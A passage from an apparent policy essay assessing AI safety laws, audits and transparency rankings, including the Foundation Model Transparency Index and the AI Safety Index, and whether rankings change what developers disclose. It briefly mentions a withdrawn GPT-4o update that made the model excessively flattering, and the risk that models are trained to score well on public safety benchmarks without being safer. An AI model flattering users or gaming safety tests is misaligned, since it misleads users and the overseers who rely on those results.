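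| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws are more useful to a registry because developers must publish the main documents. Under the European code, developers send the fullest version of a model report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. European officials can therefore check things that no outside group can, such as whether a developer's detailed results support its conclusions. But if officials decide not to act, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether that decision was right.

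The penalties differ even more. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote about the Watchtower cases. California's maximum fine for one violation would be less than half an hour of that revenue, while 3% of a year's turnover would be about $600 million. A developer with several violations could pay more in California, and a public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine. Even so, the fine alone is unlikely to delay the release of an important model.

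### Rules that developers write themselves

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's contents to the developer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The company can change the plan later. A developer with a strict plan therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague plan.

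SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In August 2025, xAI paid particular attention to requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it adopted the law's definition in its December framework. The law doesn't prescribe what a developer has to do about such a risk, or which test result is too high.

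Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, is the hardest case for supporters of this approach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model reached a given level of capability, the company would put specific safeguards in place or pause. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them. The more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary.

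In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a very costly slowdown. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict framework can make model reports less reliable. The people who write a report decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they have more to lose by finding that it has when the consequences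 are stricter.

However, Anthropic could have accepted Karnofsky's argument without dropping the consequences, by giving the decision about thresholds to someone outside the company. The argument about competitors is harder to answer, since a pause by one developer might only let a less careful one take the lead. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

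Gallagher sees the separate compliance framework as a failure that current laws can't address. She is right that the separation exempts Anthropic's more detailed promises from the duty to follow a published framework, but it probably made little difference to the change in February. SB 53 can punish a developer for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it first. Even if the scaling policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have removed the pause as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

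Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends laws that leave the details open. In Gallagher's summary, he argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. xAI's MASK limit supports his argument. If a legislature had copied it into law in 2025, every developer might now have to satisfy a test that AI Lab Watch considered nearly irrelevant to the risk. An open-ended law lets developers replace a bad standard with a better one, but it also lets them drop the standard without replacing it, as xAI did with its numerical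 limits.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She compares AI with accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules for company accounts. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which a government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the idea has at least some support inside the industry. In March 2026, the White House instead recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.

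### What an outside audit would add

An auditor can ask a developer for unpublished evidence. For Deep Think, an auditor could check Google's records to see which model was answering users between 12 and 19 February, and read the further evaluations that Google mentioned. This would probably take a few days and would settle most of the dispute.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could establish how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, what the monitoring had caught, and how the Safety Advisory Group had reached its view on autonomy. The auditor would still have to decide what the framework meant. It would help if the developer and auditor agreed on what each requirement meant before the tests, when neither knew which reading would favour the company.

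An audit would have added almost nothing in xAI's case, because the limit and the score were both public, but no one had the power to act on them. In August 2025, xAI planned to review its own compliance with the framework and let employees report problems anonymously, but it said only that it "may" publish the reviews. An outside auditor with a duty to publish would at least have forced xAI to explain why it had released the model anyway.

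Auditing can't make up for weak standards. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because, in her view, the company designed it to be easy to follow. A pass could mislead people, since "passed an independent audit" sounds much the same whether the standard was strict or lax. Outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks are also still limited, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is only beginning to build the means to do them.

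A registry could make audit results easier to interpret by recording more than a pass or a fail. It should name the framework version the auditor used, the models and dates covered, and the evidence the auditor could see. If parts of the audit have to stay confidential, the auditor could still publish a list of the commitments it examined and mark each as met, not met or impossible to determine. Readers could then look up a commitment and see whether an auditor with access to the company's records thought the company had met it.

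## Do registries and rankings change what developers disclose?

Most people who run a registry, unlike auditors, cannot insist on seeing a developer's records. They can only publish what they find and hope that the developer responds. Some of them count on a response. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the index as a way to shape AI companies as well as to measure them.

### What would count as evidence

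Developers often revise their reports, so a better report after a bad score doesn't prove that the score caused the improvement. The case is stronger if the change came after the comparison, addressed criticisms made in it, and has no better explanation. Other common explanations are a new law, competition for customers, and an incident that forced the company to respond. It also helps to know whether companies left out of the comparison made similar changes.

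In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for facial analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The rates were highest for darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group, higher than any of the three. Without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't rule out that they were improving too. But the timing of the new versions, their improvement for the group the first audit had highlighted, and the higher error rates at the two companies it had left out all suggest that the audit prompted the improvements.

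That was a change in practice, because the products made fewer mistakes. It also came after outsiders ran new tests, whereas most registries collect what developers have already published. A registry is more likely to affect what developers disclose, which can change even if their practices don't.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three times, is the longest-running test of whether scores affect disclosure. It has 100 yes/no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

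As in the AI Transparency Atlas, the points are for disclosure, not for how reassuring the facts are.

For the 2025 edition, two researchers separately scored each of 13 companies on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the companies their scores and invited corrections. The companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points.

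The average score on the index was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. It is not quite right to conclude from these scores that the index made companies much more open, or that the effect then wore off.

### The rise from 37 to 58

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers looked for public information on ten companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but this time the researchers asked each company to submit a report. Through these reports, the companies published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new.

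This is the best evidence that an index can change disclosure. The companies disclosed the new facts in documents they wrote to answer the index's questions, about seven months after the first scores. A law or a competitor would hardly explain why they answered these particular questions in this format, though either might make a company more open in general.

The rise still overstates how much more the public learned, because some of the new information was that a company didn't do something. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. That is useful to know, but much easier to disclose than the wages of people who do such work.

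### The fall from 58 to 41

The fall attracted more attention. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian article from October, said in its headline that transparency had plunged in a year. It also rightly warned readers to be careful with the comparison because the criteria had changed.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some harder. Previously, a company could earn a point with a clear but incomplete description of several things its model could do. To earn it in 2025, the company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for after pretraining.

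The companies changed too. Five of the 14 from 2024 dropped out, and they had averaged about 63. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Finally, all the companies in the 2024 edition had written their own reports, but the researchers had to write six of the 13 in 2025. The fall shrinks as these differences are removed:

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
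|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Most of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. Because the questions were harder, the two-point average fall among the seven companies might even mean that they had become slightly more open. But IBM's rise from 64 to 95 has a large effect on that average. The other six companies fell by about seven points on average, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31.

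The fairest comparison would use the same companies and only the nine unchanged indicators. The 2025 paper looks at these indicators, but it gives only examples of what companies stopped disclosing, not an overall score. Some examples are clear losses of information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs reported a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, then gave no size for its next model. Mistral lost a point because its flagship model no longer had downloadable weights, which was a decision about its business as much as about openness.

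Examples can't show whether companies disclosed less overall, but they show that a gain in disclosure can be temporary. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and left all three out in 2025, although it knew the index would score it again. Islam and Zaman found similar losses between successive open-weight models.

Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Among those that declined, one said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The last reason is odd because the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

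### Companies that write their own reports

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. One explanation is that a company can release facts that outsiders could not find. Hardly any company publishes an organisation chart of its model team, for example, but a company writing its own report can include one. For 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that had written their own report earned a point.

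The other explanation is that open companies are more likely to agree to write a report. The researchers checked this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether the model's weights can be downloaded, so writing a report can't help a company's score much. Companies that wrote their own reports still scored 4.6 out of six, against 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so both explanations are probably true.

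A score partly measures how much work a company is willing to do for the index. Anthropic didn't write its own report in 2025, although its staff discussed the researchers' version with them at length. It said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. It scored 46, five points lower than in 2024.

Some of what companies disclosed was valuable, such as the cost of a model, which outsiders find very hard to estimate. IBM revealed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and only $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, which makes models for businesses, estimated its own cost at $7–8 million, mostly for computing power. No other company gave a figure.

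The index may also have increased disclosure about how companies protect their model weights from theft. Of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would secure their weights, 11 had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, and the researchers attribute part of the improvement to companies that disclosed them for the index. The two groups are different, so comparing them can't establish how large the effect was.

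### Five large developers in the middle

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they scored 46, 41, 39, 35 and 31, which puts them between fourth and ninth place, with only DeepSeek among them. (The paper ranks them fourth to eighth in one passage, but that passage gives different scores for Anthropic and Meta from the rest of the paper.)

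*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. It reports no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Companies with similar totals also differed on individual indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70.

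The suggestion is plausible, though Meta and OpenAI reached the middle by falling. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. They may still care about avoiding the bottom of the table, but they would presumably have tried harder to stay near the top if that had mattered much to them.

Large developers also have reasons to stay silent that one or two more points on an index can't easily outweigh. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and training data, could help competitors and attackers work out its approach. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data in detail.

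### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a better test of changes in practice, because it grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts used evidence from before 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so these two editions are much easier to compare than the last two editions of the transparency index.

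| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

One company improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. The results are slightly better over a longer period. In the first edition, from December 2024, Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and Meta an F. But the indicators changed more between the early editions, and each expert decides how to weight them, so a one-grade change may reflect a different opinion of similar conduct.

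Meta's rise from sixth to fourth is the most promising case of a ranking changing disclosure. The institute credits Meta with a safety framework that explains in more detail how the company identifies and models risks, which is the kind of improvement such an index is meant to encourage. However, the institute notes that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Those deadlines explain the timing at least as well as the ranking does.

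xAI is among those five companies, yet its grade fell from D to F. The reviewers found no procedure that connected its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing models. A company can therefore publish a fuller document and still get a worse grade if the document changes little about what it does.

The grades for each area show a similar difference between disclosure and practice. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. The best grade for plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe was a D+. The comparison is a little rough because the information-sharing grade also covers companies' positions on regulation. But the four top-ranked companies are also the four that weakened their promises to pause development, and their high ranks did not prevent that.

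As in the transparency index, companies that cooperated did better. The institute sent every company a survey, and the five that returned it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are the top five in the table. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators, but that alone couldn't explain the difference. The survey also lets companies describe unpublished policies, such as those on whistleblowing.

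### OpenAI's evaluations hub

Individual cases can reveal more about motives than averages can. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, newspapers reported that it was rushing its safety tests, and it had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. On 14 May it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that it promised to update regularly. TechCrunch described the criticism of OpenAI in its report on the launch, *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (2025).

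The hub showed how OpenAI's models handled harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual questions and conflicting instructions. It included GPT-4.1, so it partly filled the gap critics had pointed out. OpenAI could also use it to publish new results after a model's launch, which it normally doesn't do with a system card.

The timing fits the idea that criticism changed disclosure, but OpenAI's disclosure fell short of the full system card critics had wanted. The hub included only selected scores, and none from tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology. OpenAI chose the tests and could also choose when to update them.

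There are other explanations. The withdrawn update would have prompted many companies to talk more about safety. OpenAI also added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on the day it opened the hub, which gave it a practical reason to have some results ready. And the criticism came mainly from journalists and researchers who had noticed one missing report, not from a ranking. The episode is reasonable evidence that a conspicuous gap can embarrass a company into publishing something, but it doesn't show much about the effect of a score.

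### The child-safety classifier card

A later case that fits more closely involves classifiers that companies use to estimate whether a new image shows the sexual abuse of a child. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that the makers of these tools published almost nothing about how well the classifiers worked. Margaret Mitchell had led the paper that proposed model cards.

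François and colleagues pointed out that developers can build a classifier for child sexual abuse images in two ways. They can train it on confirmed abuse images, or combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. The combined version can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible. An engineer choosing a product usually couldn't find out which method it used or what its error rates were. François and colleagues wanted developers to report these rates by skin tone, gender, age and region, and separately for photographs and AI-generated images.

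In November, OpenAI released a classifier with a model card. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on images from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The card describes the model's design, intended use and limitations, and reports its performance by estimated age, race and sex.

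The classifier's main signal caught only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A company that only wanted praise would probably have left out such a bad result.

The card came seven months after the call and answered several of its specific requests, so its timing and content fit the idea that the call influenced it. But three of the five people who wrote the November article praising the card had also written the April article, and even they don't claim that the earlier article led OpenAI to act. OpenAI had published cards for its other models for years and may simply have done the same here. It was also new to this market, which gave it more reason than an established supplier to show how its product performs.

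A better test will be whether the established suppliers now publish their own cards. François and colleagues report that the classifiers platforms mention most often are Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API. If both companies published error rates by race within a year, OpenAI's card would be a likely cause, because customers who had seen it could ask the two companies about their own error rates.

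The card can protect children only if OpenAI improves the classifier or the platforms that use it adjust for its weaknesses, for instance by sending more images to human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to investigate the causes of the disparity and demonstrate improvement.

### When readers act on disclosure

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied public disclosure schemes such as nutrition labels and toxic pollution reports. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they argue that publishing information has an effect only through a chain of responses. Readers have to come across the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice that their choices have changed, realise why, and decide that improving is worthwhile. If any step fails, even accurate and complete information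 may achieve nothing.

System cards often fail at the first step because users don't read them. Someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday won't first read a 30,000-word card for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI can't easily tell whether a customer left because of something in the card. A bank choosing a model for its own software has more reason to read the card, since it has to compare suppliers anyway and may be liable if the model misbehaves. It can also tell the suppliers it rejects why it rejected them.

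The scores in the 2025 transparency index fit this pattern. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. These groups are small, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling to businesses. But IBM promotes the security and governance of its models when advertising them to companies, so it probably expects openness to win customers.

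François and colleagues describe a similar pattern for model cards in general. Hundreds of models compete for developers' attention, and developers have trusted the suppliers that documented theirs. But child safety has fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting new abuse images, and switching between them is expensive, so a supplier could publish nothing and keep its customers.

*What's documented in AI?*, the 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, tested how users respond to documentation. The researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had no card or only a sparse one, and found a moderate association between the new cards and higher weekly downloads. This suggests users care about documentation, which would give developers a selfish reason to write it.

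But 42 models is a small sample, and download counts don't show whether anyone read the cards. The fuller cards might have raised downloads only by making the models easier to find in Hugging Face's label-based search. The researchers also wrote the cards themselves, so the experiment couldn't show whether developers notice the extra downloads and document their next model better.

The study's other results suggest that developers respond selectively. Most models with many downloads had a card, and developers usually filled in the section on training. They most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. If downloads are the reward for documentation, developers have much more reason to explain how to use a model than where it fails.

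### The restaurants of Los Angeles

For years, the favourite example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County displayed in their windows. The county introduced the grades in January 1998, after a television programme had filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras. A restaurant that scored at least 90 out of 100 in its inspection received an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C.

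Restaurant hygiene grades provide nearly ideal conditions for Fung, Graham and Weil's chain. Customers see the grade when they are deciding where to eat and need no expertise to understand it. The owner can see both the grade and the takings, and can try to improve them by cleaning the kitchen.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after the county introduced hygiene grades, and their revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Advocates of disclosure have cited the 20% figure ever since.

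In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined whether Los Angeles's restaurant grades had reduced illness, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original study's method to other Southern California counties, they found the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed how they graded restaurants.

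Their result doesn't show that grades are useless. Diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A, and owners may still have cleaned their kitchens. But without the fall in illness, the higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. Owners might have learned what inspectors look for, and inspectors might have raised some scores from 89 to 90 so that the restaurant got an A instead of a B.

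Restaurant grades were simple, had a captive audience and could be checked against an obvious measure of harm, yet researchers took 16 years to discover that the best-known result was probably wrong. AI indexes cover longer reports, have fewer readers and lack an agreed measure of harm, so their effects will probably be harder to establish. Showing that a ranking has made models safer would require much better evidence than a rising score. Ho sits on the transparency index's advisory board, according to Stanford CRFM, and may make that point himself.

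### Writing for the score

Companies that care about a ranking may start to write their disclosures to score well on it. In 2025, the index team gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of these examples, and IBM received the highest score in the index's history.

This isn't necessarily a problem. A common format makes answers easier to compare, and IBM's $10 million figure is useful whatever the company's reason for publishing it. The same researchers want every company to write such reports. But a company might find ways to earn points without telling readers anything useful.

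Under the 2025 edition's rules, a company that lacks a piece of information because a supplier holds it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. A developer that rents its computers, for example, could earn the point for energy use without giving a figure. The rule is fair to small companies, which can't publish what they don't know, but readers who see only the total would assume these companies had disclosed their energy use. A separate label for "held by a supplier" would avoid this.

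A company might also put effort into the index that would have been more useful in its own reports. Its customers read the model card or documentation when they choose a model, and few will look for a 100-question form on a university website. The researchers ask companies to answer fully in the form rather than refer to existing documents, which helps the scorers but makes submissions longer. They could instead give a point only if the information also appears in the company's own documentation, where more customers would see it.

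Better searches of public documents would reduce the advantage of submitting a report. For the six companies that didn't submit one in 2025, the researchers had an AI agent search for the same information as their own team. On average, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked convincing, so experts had to check all its results. It was most helpful for policies and usage information scattered across many web pages, and least helpful for details of data and training.

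Changing the questions also makes it harder for companies to tailor their disclosures to the index, since they can't prepare for indicators they haven't seen. But it is part of why the 2024 and 2025 averages can't be compared. An index could keep a fixed core of perhaps 30 indicators, publish a separate score for them every year, and change the rest as the technology develops. The core score would show whether companies were disclosing more, and a large gap between the two scores would suggest that they were preparing for familiar questions.

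The problem is more serious for indexes that grade safety practice. The AI Safety Index includes models' results on several public safety benchmarks, and a developer could train its model to do well on those tests without making it safer in other situations. Private tests would help, as they do for measures of capability. Expert reviewers can also mark down a company whose benchmark results look better than its conduct, but they may disagree about when that has happened, and a company can't tell exactly what to change to get a better grade.
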